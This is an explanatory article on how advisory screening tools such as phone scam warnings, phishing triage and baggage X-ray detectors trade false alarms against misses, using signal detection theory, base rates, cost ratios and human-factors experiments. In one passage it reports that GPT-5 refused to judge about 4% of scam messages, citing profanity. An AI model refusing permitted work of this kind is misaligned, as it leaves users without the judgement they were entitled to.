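# False alarms, missed threats and user trust in advisory AI screening tools

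## What advisory screening tools do and how they err

An advisory screening tool examines a stream of cases, such as text messages, emails or suitcases, and flags the ones that may be threats. It leaves the decision to a person, who can act on the alert or overrule it. The tool can err by flagging a harmless case, which is a false alarm, or by failing to flag a real threat, which is a miss. How often each error happens depends on how well the tool separates threats from harmless cases, how readily its operators have set it to alert, and how rare threats are.

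Scam warnings on phones are probably the most familiar advisory screening tool. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a model that runs on the phone, looks for suspicious patterns during a text conversation, and shows a "likely scam" warning that the user can dismiss. On Pixel phones, the user can also mark the message as not a scam. Google cautions that the feature may not catch every scam.

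Similarly, a phishing triage assistant helps security analysts by sorting emails that employees report as suspected phishing (impersonating a trusted sender to steal passwords or money). Microsoft sells one that runs on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. At a baggage checkpoint, an explosives detector marks the part of an X-ray image where the material resembles an explosive, and an officer decides whether to open the bag.

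A blocking tool makes the decision itself. If an email gateway deletes a message, the recipient never learns that there was a decision to overrule. Real products often combine blocking and advice. Android Central's *Google Messages now has smarter detection to tackle tricky scam messages* reports that Google's texting app moves some suspected scams to the spam folder and attaches a warning to others. Microsoft's triage assistant also closes some reports as false alarms on its own, so it is only partly advisory.

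A tool can be advisory when it raises an alert but automatic when it does not. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) describes a simulated subway checkpoint where students searched baggage images for guns, knives, scissors and cutters. In one mode, they saw every image with the message "Danger" or "Safe". In another, the software hid the images it labelled "Safe", so the students could overrule an alert but could not catch a miss. For any tool, it is worth asking whether a person can reverse each type of output.

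### The four outcomes

Every case is either a threat or harmless, and the tool either alerts or stays silent, which gives four outcomes.

| | Real threat | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate, known as sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning, is the share of real threats that the tool flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags, or one minus specificity in medical terms. The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are real threats.

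A false alarm rate of 5% means that the tool flags 5% of harmless cases. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which can be very different when threats are rare.

### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Signal detection theory is the standard account of decisions like these. If the tool scores each message by how much it resembles a scam, the scores of harmless messages form one bell-shaped curve and the scores of scams form another, centered on higher scores. The curves overlap because a bank's genuine fraud warning can look a lot like a scam, and a patient scammer's opening text can look like small talk.

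The tool flags every item that scores above its alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more scams but also flags more harmless items. Raising it reduces both. As long as some harmless items score at least as high as some scams, no threshold can eliminate both missed scams and false alarms.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the tool discriminates. The usual symbol is *d′*:

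*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is about 1.28. The formula assumes that the two curves have the same spread, which is only roughly true of real scores.

One of the simulated detectors that Zhou configured shows the trade in numbers. It sorted bags into four grades: "Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" and "Safe". Out of every 100 bags, 30 contained a forbidden item. Counting more of the grades as alerts has the same effect as lowering the threshold:

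| Grades that count as an alert | Hits, of 30 threats | False alarms, of 70 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger" only | 17 (57%) | 5 (7%) |
| "Danger" and "Warning" | 24 (80%) | 14 (20%) |
| Everything except "Safe" | 28 (93%) | 30 (43%) |

In every row, *d′* is between 1.6 and 1.7, so the detector is equally good throughout and only its mix of errors changes. Zhou also configured a better detector, with a *d′* of 2.56. In the middle row, it has 27 hits and 7 false alarms, so it makes fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the first detector. Only better discrimination can reduce both at once, and it has to come from a better model or from more information about each case, such as the whole conversation instead of a single message.

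### Ten thousand messages

In an invented example, a phone tool screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are scams, so the base rate is 1%. The tool has a sensitive setting and a strict one.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Hits | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Correct silences | 9,405 | 9,801 |
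| Share of alerts that are real | 15.4% (90 of 585) | 41.4% (70 of 169) |
| Share of silences that are right | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The last two rows are the *predictive value of an alert* and the *predictive value of silence*. They matter most to the user, who sees whether the tool raised an alert and has to guess whether a threat is present.

The formula above gives a *d′* of 2.93 at the sensitive setting and 2.85 at the strict one, so the two settings are nearly the same tool with different thresholds. Going from sensitive to strict removes 396 false alarms but misses 20 more scams, or about 20 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, and the two are rarely equally harmful. To combine the 90% hit rate with the 1% false alarm rate, the tool would need a *d′* of about 3.6.

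If 100 of 10,000 messages are scams, a tool with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate will flag 90 scams and 495 harmless messages, so about 85% of its alerts will be wrong. This happens because the base rate of scams is low. Raising the hit rate by one percentage point would catch one more scam, while lowering the false alarm rate by one percentage point would prevent 99 false alarms.

The calculation is shorter with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a message is a scam are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate. At the sensitive setting, that ratio is 90/5, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 99, a 15.4% probability that the flagged message is a scam. At the strict setting, the ratio is 70, so the odds become 70 to 99, a probability of 41.4%.

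The high predictive value of the absence of a flag also comes mostly from the base rate. A user who had no tool and treated every message as safe would still be right 99% of the time. The tool's contribution is clearer from the proportion of scams among unflagged messages, which is about one in 940 at the sensitive setting and one in 330 at the strict setting, compared with one in 100 with no tool.

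Both values change when the same tool is used where threats are more common. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, Microsoft says 90% of the emails that people report as phishing are harmless. The base rate among reported emails is therefore 10%, which is this high because employees have already screened them once. At that rate, two thirds of the sensitive setting's alerts would be correct. Unflagged emails would be less reliably safe, though, with about one in 87 being phishing at the sensitive setting and one in 31 at the strict setting.

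This is also why accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance in daily use. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a spam classifier to a hit rate of 98.66% and a false alarm rate of 0.82%. If half of all messages were spam, 99% of its alerts would be correct. They calculated that this share drops to 86% when spam is 5% of messages. The same formula gives 55% when spam is 1% of messages.

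Nobody seems to have a firm base rate for scam texts. Salman and colleagues cite spam shares from 13% in an older collection to 35% of texts worldwide, but those figures include advertising. A review, *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), lists a Korean dataset with 615 phishing texts among 43,209 messages, or 1.4%, though the share on people's phones could differ from the share in a collected dataset. The 1% in the example is therefore a plausible assumption.

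### Compliance and reliance on silence

An alert and a silence carry different information, so a user can trust one without trusting the other. Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, named the two responses. In his 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light, and the results hinted at two separate dimensions of trust. His 2004 paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, made the distinction explicit.

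*Compliance* is acting on an alert. *Reliance* is not taking precautions as long as the tool gives no alert. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for this, because "reliance" has a much broader everyday meaning. For example, a phone user complies by deleting a flagged message, and relies on silence by tapping the link in a message because no warning appeared.

According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), compliance should in principle depend only on the predictive value of an alert, and reliance only on the predictive value of silence. In practice, users also change their behaviour after they experience errors, and not always in the way this principle prescribes.

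Wiczorek and colleagues also give a way to measure both. A person has a threshold too, meaning how much evidence they need before they call something a threat. Signal detection theory estimates it as

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

using the person's own hits and false alarms. A low *c* means that the person calls "threat" readily. Compliance is then the amount by which an alert lowers *c*, compared with the same person working without the tool, and reliance is the amount by which silence raises it. Zero means that the tool changed nothing. The comparison is necessary because someone who deletes every text from a stranger will delete the flagged ones as well, and the tool deserves no credit for that.

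People also differ in whether they check before acting on a tool's advice. Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* illustrates this with a smoke detector. Leaving the building as soon as it sounds is *blind* compliance, while looking for smoke and then leaving is *verified* compliance. The same distinction applies to how people respond when the detector is silent.

### Error rates of current scam detectors

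Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues benchmarked nine language models in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, published in July 2026. They collected 2,742 messages and posts from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers, and labelled each one "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". The best model overall with a plain instruction, OpenAI's o1, caught 92% of the scams. It also recognised 58% of the clean items, and 66% of the items it called scams were scams. A false alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the model may have labelled some of the remaining clean items "uncertain" rather than "scam".

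A high hit rate alone is little evidence that a screening tool works. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, caught 98.5% of scams but correctly labelled only 2% of clean messages as clean. When it labelled an item a scam, it was right 48% of the time. Since 47% of the items in the collection were scams, the label gave almost no information.

The benchmark also shows that rewording the instruction can trade missed scams against false alarms, as moving a threshold does, without any change to a numerical setting. With the plain instruction, GPT-4 Turbo caught 83% of scams, and 67% of its scam verdicts were right. When Topcuoglu and colleagues told it to write the best argument for each side first, it caught 64%, and 81% of its scam verdicts were right. With a list of common scam signs in the instruction, it caught 92%, and 63% of its scam verdicts were right.

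All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the newer tests deserve more weight. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) gave five models 300 synthetic conversations about renting a home, one turn at a time, and counted any advice to verify, beware or stop as an intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed fewer scams and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, which a different threshold could not explain. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports that its system caught 126 of 128 scam conversations and raised false alarms on 4 of 150 others. Salman and colleagues sent real texts to three phone apps that filter spam. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three language models and Jev 1.13 on 1,500 emails. Jev, which returns a label and a confidence value instead of text, made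 the fewest errors.

The last column below applies the 1% base rate to each result.

| Test | System | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Real share of alerts at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 1.7% | 37% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 55% | 20% | 3% |
| *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* | Its own detector | 98% | 2.7% | 27% |
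| Salman and colleagues | Mezo app | 92% | 4.1% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues | SMS Shield app | 73% | 7.9% | 9% |
| Salman and colleagues | VeroSMS app | 76% | 13% | 6% |
| Malik and colleagues | Jev 1.13 | 98% | 38% | 3% |

The rows are not a ranking, since every test used different material. The email test is the weakest because its models were given the sender, the subject line and a few summary fields, such as a count of spelling errors, but not the text of the email.

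Accuracy also depends on the type of scam. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu et al., 2026) tested four models on 175,430 scam exchanges reported by Reddit users. The models did well on fake toll and postal notices, which follow templates, but missed "wrong number" scams most often, since those open with an innocent text and build up slowly. A model fine-tuned for fraud detection raised false alarms on 60% of harmless chats. GPT-5's interface refused to judge about 4% of the scams, citing inappropriate content such as profanity, and the four-way table doesn't cover refusals. Developers who build a tool on such a model have to decide whether a refusal should trigger an alert.

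The false alarm rates are the least certain of these figures, and at a low base rate they matter most. The 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a single false alarm in 60 legitimate conversations, and Xu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 5%. At 5%, 16% of its alerts would be correct instead of 37%. The agentic detector's 2.7% may well understate the rate on a phone that also receives delivery notices and genuine bank warnings, because the 150 harmless conversations in its test were ordinary chats that did not resemble scams.

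## Weighing the cost of a false alarm against a missed threat

In the example of 10,000 messages, the sensitive setting catches 20 more scams than the strict one and raises 396 more false alarms. Choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, a number called the cost ratio. Accuracy tests can't determine this ratio, because it depends on what happens to people after each error.

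### What each error costs and who pays

| Tool | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scam warning on a phone | The user loses money | The user discards a genuine message, and its sender gets no reply |
| Phishing triage | An attacker gets into the employer's systems | Analysts lose time, and real reports wait longer |
| Weapons or explosives screening | Passengers or bystanders are injured or killed | An innocent person faces a search and a delay, or armed police after a false gun alert |
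| Police face search | A suspect stays unidentified | Police investigate an innocent person |

The cost of a missed threat is usually easier to see than the cost of a false alarm. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, cite an estimate that scams cost people $1.026 trillion worldwide in 2023, and say the losses can also lead to depression and family breakdown.

A false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed threat, but false alarms are much more common. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats a false alarm mainly as extra work for a security analyst. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, 396 extra false alarms take 33 hours, or about 1 hour 40 minutes for each extra scam caught.

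Medical screening has better records of what happens to people after a false alarm. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* reports that among women whose mammograms (breast X-rays) wrongly suggested cancer, doctors had declared only 64% free of cancer after six months, and all of them only after two years. In UK data, 2.3% of women with a false alarm had surgery to remove part of the breast (a lumpectomy).

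The people who set the threshold often don't bear the consequences of either error. An engineer at a phone company doesn't lose savings when the tool misses a scam, or a job offer when it flags a genuine call. The complaints the company receives probably overrepresent false alarms, because users notice a false alarm at once but may never connect a loss to a missing warning. This gives the company an incentive to warn less, while an agency that would be blamed for an attack has an incentive to warn more.

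UK police disagreed over this trade-off in their face searches. The software compares a suspect's face with images in the Police National Database and returns possible matches for officers to investigate. After tests found that it was biased, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for returning a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Those percentages don't separate true matches from false ones, so they can't show how many suspects the higher threshold would have missed.

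The forces knew that they were losing leads and could object. People whom the software wrongly matched were in a much weaker position. Even the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the bias only the week before, its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

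The false alarm rate also differed greatly by race. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, puts it at 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. An overall rate can hide this gap. If police searched for 10,000 people who were not in the database, of whom 9,000 were white, 500 Asian and 500 Black, the software would wrongly match about 51 of them. The overall false alarm rate would be only 0.5%, but 93% of the false matches would be Asian or Black people, who make up a tenth of the group.

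### The threshold that minimises cost

Once someone has put a cost on each error, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let *C*_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and *C*_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative). If a message has a probability *p* of being a scam, an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, because it does harm only if the message is genuine. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

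*p* × *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > *t\** = *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for doctors by comparing the gain from treating a sick patient with the loss from treating a healthy one.

The threshold *t\** depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is *R* times as bad, *t\** is 1/(1 + *R*). An *R* of 19 gives a threshold of 5%, and an *R* of 49 gives 2%. A threshold of 50%, a common default, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

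Chowdhury and Tanvir used this formula in a simulation of security alerts. They assumed that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%, and compared that threshold with 50% and 70%. An analyst who escalates alerts only above 70% is acting as if a false alarm were 2.3 times as bad as a miss, which few security teams would endorse. The 9.1% threshold greatly reduced the total cost. This is weak evidence for the formula because the simulation measured cost with the same ten-to-one ratio used to set the threshold, and no analysts took part.

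The formula also requires calibrated scores, meaning that 5% of the messages with a score of 5% really are scams. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) illustrate the effect of poor calibration by dividing every score from a cancer model by ten. The model still ranks patients in the right order, but a man with a 40% risk now sees 4% and decides against a biopsy.

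Scam detectors can easily have this problem, because developers often train them on collections in which about half the messages are scams. If only 1% of the messages on a phone are scams, a 50% score from such a model corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula for *t\** because a calibrated score already includes it.

The derivation also assumes that one error doesn't change the cost of the next and that someone acts on every alert. In practice, users ignore some alerts, and staff may not have time to check them all.

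It also treats all misses as equally harmful, and all false alarms as equally harmful, although losing a pension is much worse than losing $20. A developer can partly correct for this by setting a lower threshold for messages that ask for a bank transfer than for those that ask for a survey response. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, point out that a confident mistake can do more harm than a hesitant one. If a tool displays its confidence, flagging a genuine bank message with a 95% scam score is worse than flagging it with a 10% score.

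### Net benefit

A tool with only two settings doesn't need a formula for *t\**. In the message example, the sensitive setting is better only if one miss is worse than 396/20 = 19.8 false alarms.

Net benefit extends this comparison to any number of settings or tools. Vickers and Elkin introduced it for medical prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). In its simplest form,

net benefit = hits − false alarms / cost ratio

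The result is measured in hits. A net benefit of 65 means the tool is as useful as one that catches 65 scams with no false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg compare net benefit to the profit of a trader who earns in one currency and spends in another, with the cost ratio as the exchange rate.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, write the formula with a threshold probability instead of a cost ratio, and divide the result by the number of cases. The two versions always rank tools in the same order, because the odds at the threshold are the inverse of the cost ratio. For example, if a man would have a biopsy when his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

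The table gives the net benefit of each setting in the message example and of a tool that warns about every message. A tool that never warns always has a net benefit of zero.

| Cost ratio | Strict setting | Sensitive setting | Warning on every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −29.0 | −405.0 | −9,800.0 |
| 19 | 64.8 | 63.9 | −421.1 |
| 49 | 68.0 | 79.9 | −102.0 |
| 1,000 | 69.9 | 89.5 | 90.1 |

The strict setting is best when a miss is between 1.4 and 19.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the sensitive setting is best from there up to about 940 times. Whoever chooses the setting therefore only needs to judge whether a miss is more or less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is about 20 times as bad, either setting will do.

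These figures somewhat overstate the tool's benefit, because they include every scam it flags, even those the user would have recognised without help.

### Where a cost ratio can come from

The simplest way to get a cost ratio is to ask users how many cases they would check to find one real threat. In the 2019 guide, an imaginary doctor is willing to do up to 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Nine of the 10 would be unnecessary, so the doctor's cost ratio is 9. Similarly, a security analyst who would open at most 20 reported emails to find one real phishing attempt has a ratio of 19.

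Loss data can give a ratio too. Suppose scam victims lose $1,000 on average, 2% of people who get an unflagged scam fall for it, and a false alarm costs $1 in wasted time and lost messages. A miss then has an expected cost of $20, which is 20 times the cost of a false alarm. If 5% of people fall for it, the ratio is 50. These numbers are invented, but they show that the ratio depends heavily on how often people are fooled, which is hard to measure outside a laboratory.

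The cost of a false alarm can be even harder to measure. Health economists measure harm in quality-adjusted life years, where 1 is a year in full health. *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs*, a systematic review, found five studies that measured the harm of a false alarm in breast screening, with estimates from 0 to 0.26 (about three months of healthy life). Studies also disagree about how long distress lasts. According to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, two European studies found psychological effects three years after a false alarm, while in an American study the extra anxiety had gone within a year.

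In a choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of options that differ in how many threats they catch and how many false alarms they raise. From the choices, they work out how many extra false alarms people would accept to catch one more threat, without having to add up separate costs.

*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) examined how 72 patients and 50 health professionals weighed false alarms against missed cancers in bowel scans. Each person chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that would find one more cancer for every 5,000 people screened. Over a series of questions, the number of extra false alarms from the enhanced scan rose from zero to 4,250. Participants knew that a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel), and that one colonoscopy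 in 500 perforates the bowel. A second series of questions covered polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

The median participant accepted 2,250 extra false alarms to detect one extra cancer, and 6 to detect one extra polyp. Patients accepted far more false alarms than professionals did.

Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, surveyed 1,018 UK adults online. In each of nine questions, respondents chose one of two screening programmes for an unnamed cancer, or no screening. The programmes differed in their numbers of cancers, deaths, false alarms, misses and overdiagnoses (cancers that would never have caused harm) among 1,000 people over a lifetime of screening. In the statistical model of these choices, each extra false alarm lowered a programme's appeal by 0.002 and each extra miss by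 0.022. A miss therefore counted about 11 times as much as a false alarm, although rounding in the smaller number means the ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 15.

| Study | Threat | Who chose | False alarms per extra threat caught | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues | Bowel cancer | Patients | 4,250 | 0.02% |
| Boone and colleagues | Bowel cancer | Professionals | 1,250 | 0.08% |
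| Boone and colleagues | Polyp | Patients | 22 | 4% |
| Boone and colleagues | Polyp | Professionals | 6 | 14% |
| Dennison and colleagues | Unnamed cancer | UK adults | About 11 | 8% |

The gap between 11 and 4,250 arises partly because Dennison and colleagues counted deaths separately, so their weight for a missed cancer leaves out the risk of death, which is most of what makes a miss frightening. In their model, one death counted as much as roughly 140 false alarms.

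The larger numbers also seem unreliable. The median patient's answer of 4,250 was the highest option available, so the true figure could be higher. That answer also implies accepting eight or nine bowel perforations to find one more cancer, and few patients probably calculated this.

It isn't clear that participants were responding to the counts at all. The median participant gave up 45 percentage points of specificity to find more cancers and 15 points to find more polyps, only a threefold difference. The rest of the gap between 2,250 and 6 arises because polyps are 125 times as common as cancers in the scenario. Participants saw both percentages and counts, and if they reacted mostly to the percentages, the ratios are weak evidence of how many false alarms they would tolerate.

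Many people also refused to make any trade-off. A quarter of Boone and colleagues' participants, nearly all of them patients, chose the enhanced cancer scan however many false alarms it raised. They did so even after the researchers showed extra slides about the harms, which persuaded about a third of those who had at first refused. In the UK survey, about two-thirds of participants belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. An average cost ratio doesn't describe these people well.

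A developer of a scam warning could therefore borrow the method, but the numbers are specific to cancer. People are invited to screening every year or more, while messages arrive all day, so false alarms add up much faster on a phone. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* has a useful procedure for deciding what to ask about. It started with 13 features of a screening test and used a ranking exercise with 100 people to cut them to four, including false alarms and misses.

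Surveys can't settle whose answers should count. Boone and colleagues raise the question of whether to use patients' or professionals' answers, but leave it open. The question is even harder when misses harm one group and false alarms harm another, as with police face searches. An alternative in such cases is public deliberation, in which a small group of citizens hears evidence from different sides, discusses it and makes a recommendation. Two community juries in Australia have considered whether to invite women aged 70 to 74 for mammograms. Nobody seems to have published a cost ratio for scam warnings from either a jury or a survey.

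### Should misses always count for more?

Tan and colleagues expect their scam-screening tool to produce more false alarms than misses, and think this is reasonable. They argue that a bank or government office with an urgent message can usually reach someone in another way, whereas a scam victim often can't get the money back.

This is a good argument for a cost ratio well above 1. It works better for banks than for a recruiter, a new customer or a relative with a new phone number, who may have no other way to get in touch. It also doesn't show that preventing misses should always take priority. In the message example, a cost ratio above 940 would favour a warning on every message, which would give the user no information.

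False alarms can also cause misses, because people who have seen many of them may stop paying attention to the real warnings. If every *N* false alarms lead a user to ignore one later warning about a real scam, the full cost of a false alarm is *C*_FP + *C*_FN/*N*. The cost ratio is then

*C*_FN / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN/*N*)

which is always less than *N*, however terrible a miss is. With an *N* of 15, the 396 extra false alarms at the sensitive setting would cause about 26 later misses, which is more than the 20 scams that the setting gains. With an *N* of 50, they would cause about 8, and the sensitive setting could still be worthwhile.

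Evidence from breast screening is mixed on whether a false alarm deters people from later screening. *The WISDOM Study* cites research in which a single false alarm reduced later attendance by 37%. But Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women who had had a false alarm, and 98% said they would attend again. This was despite 29% being anxious about breast cancer 18 months later, compared with 13% of women whose mammogram had been clear. Attendance is better evidence than stated intentions, so the 98% figure probably understates the deterrent effect.

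Even a 37% drop in attendance after a false alarm would cause few missed cancers in breast screening. Only about 5 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, so most who skip a round would have had nothing to find, and it would take at least 540 false alarms to cause one missed cancer in the next round. The number could be far lower for phone scam warnings, because a user who stops reading them or turns them off loses the tool's protection against every later scam.

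## How users respond to false alarms and to misses

Experiments can measure how many false alarms it takes before a user ignores a genuine warning. Most of the relevant ones used simulated aircraft, control rooms and baggage checkpoints rather than phones.

The basic prediction is that false alarms make users less likely to act on warnings (compliance), while misses make them less likely to assume all is well when there is no warning (reliance). A phone user who has seen ten false scam warnings would start to dismiss them, but would have no new reason to doubt messages that arrive without a warning.

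### The cry-wolf effect

Researchers call the loss of compliance after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a 2024 University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler traces the name to work by Breznitz in 1984. Users may refuse to respond to alarms or only respond late.

People often follow alarms at about the rate at which the alarms are right, so they act on roughly 70% of alarms that are 70% accurate. This is called probability matching. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, it is a poor strategy for someone with no other information, because following every such alarm gives the right answer 70% of the time, while following a random 70% of them does so only 58% of the time. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, which Schuler reviews, just under 10% of participants instead settled on following every alarm when the alarms were right 75% of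 the time and none when they were right 25% of the time.

The cry-wolf effect also depends on whether people can check an alarm. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. Participants who couldn't check the alarms ignored many of them when few were real. Those who could look up the underlying data ignored far fewer, even when looking it up took more effort. But participants started ignoring alarms again when the researchers gave them more work on a second task.

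A security analyst can usually open a reported email and inspect it, so false alarms will probably take up time at first and lead the analyst to ignore alerts once the queue gets long. A phone user who gets a warning about a text that appears to be from their bank often can't check it quickly, and is more like the participants who ignored alarms.

### Experiments that separated the two errors

Dixon and Wickens tested the basic prediction in 2006. Their participants flew a simulated drone through 10 missions while an alarm helped them watch for system failures. There were 10 failures, and the imperfect alarms either gave 5 false alarms or missed 5 failures. According to Schuler, participants detected failures less well when the alarm gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures. This is roughly what the prediction implies, since people who don't trust the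 alarm's silence have to divert attention from other work.

False alarms may also have made people less likely to rely on the absence of an alarm, but there were too few errors to be sure. Eye-tracking results in Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also a small study, were consistent with this. When false alarms were frequent, pilots looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

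In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal article 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley exposed people to many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, and the students had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The false-alarm-prone alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The miss-prone alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

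The false-alarm-prone alarm caught every problem, and 56% of its alerts were real, while the miss-prone alarm gave no false alerts but was right in 56% of the cases where it stayed silent. The students knew which error to expect, so those with the false-alarm-prone alarm could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
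| Seconds to respond to a failure, in trials with a true alarm | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

In the no-alarm column, the response time comes from the corresponding trials.

As predicted, students with the miss-prone alarm responded to its alerts as quickly as if it had been perfect, but they kept watching the gauge and controlled the joystick less well. They caught about 95% of the failures that the alarm missed.

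False alarms worsened how students responded both when an alarm sounded and when it was silent. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took about four times as long to respond to genuine alarms as those with the perfect one, and were slower than students with no alarm. They still acted on 93% of the genuine alarms, so the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay while they checked. Their joystick control was also poor before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they had no need to. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups.

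This is fairly weak evidence that false alarms reduce reliance on silence in general. Each group had at most eight students, and the difference in joystick error between the two imperfect alarms was not statistically significant. The false-alarm-prone alarm also sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for a likely alarm. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but note that any such preparation didn't make responses faster. A scam warning on one message in 17, as in the sensitive setting of the earlier example, would give users little reason to prepare.

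### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. Later researchers have disagreed about whether this is generally true and why it would be.

One possible reason is that false alarms are more noticeable. A person can often tell at once that an alarm is false, but may discover a miss much later or never. Someone who keeps seeing false alarms may decide that the tool is bad and stop trusting it even when it raises no alarm.

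Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making the two errors equally noticeable. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with a collision warning aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Trust fell by a similar amount with both aids. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid's warnings and relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid's silence, which matches the basic prediction.

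The result suggests that much of the apparent asymmetry comes from how visible the errors are. It doesn't rule out a smaller spillover, because the same ordering would appear if false alarms reduced reliance a little and misses reduced it a lot.

Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, also found no general asymmetry between the effects of false alarms and misses. They were following up earlier evidence that false alarms put people off an aid more than misses do, even when the two errors look alike. Participants searched simulated baggage images alone, with an aid prone to false alarms, or with an aid prone to misses. A points system encouraged some to report threats readily and others to report them sparingly. People with the miss-prone aid were faster to report a threat that was present, whatever their own tendency. But overall, neither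 speed nor accuracy showed that false alarms were more harmful than misses.

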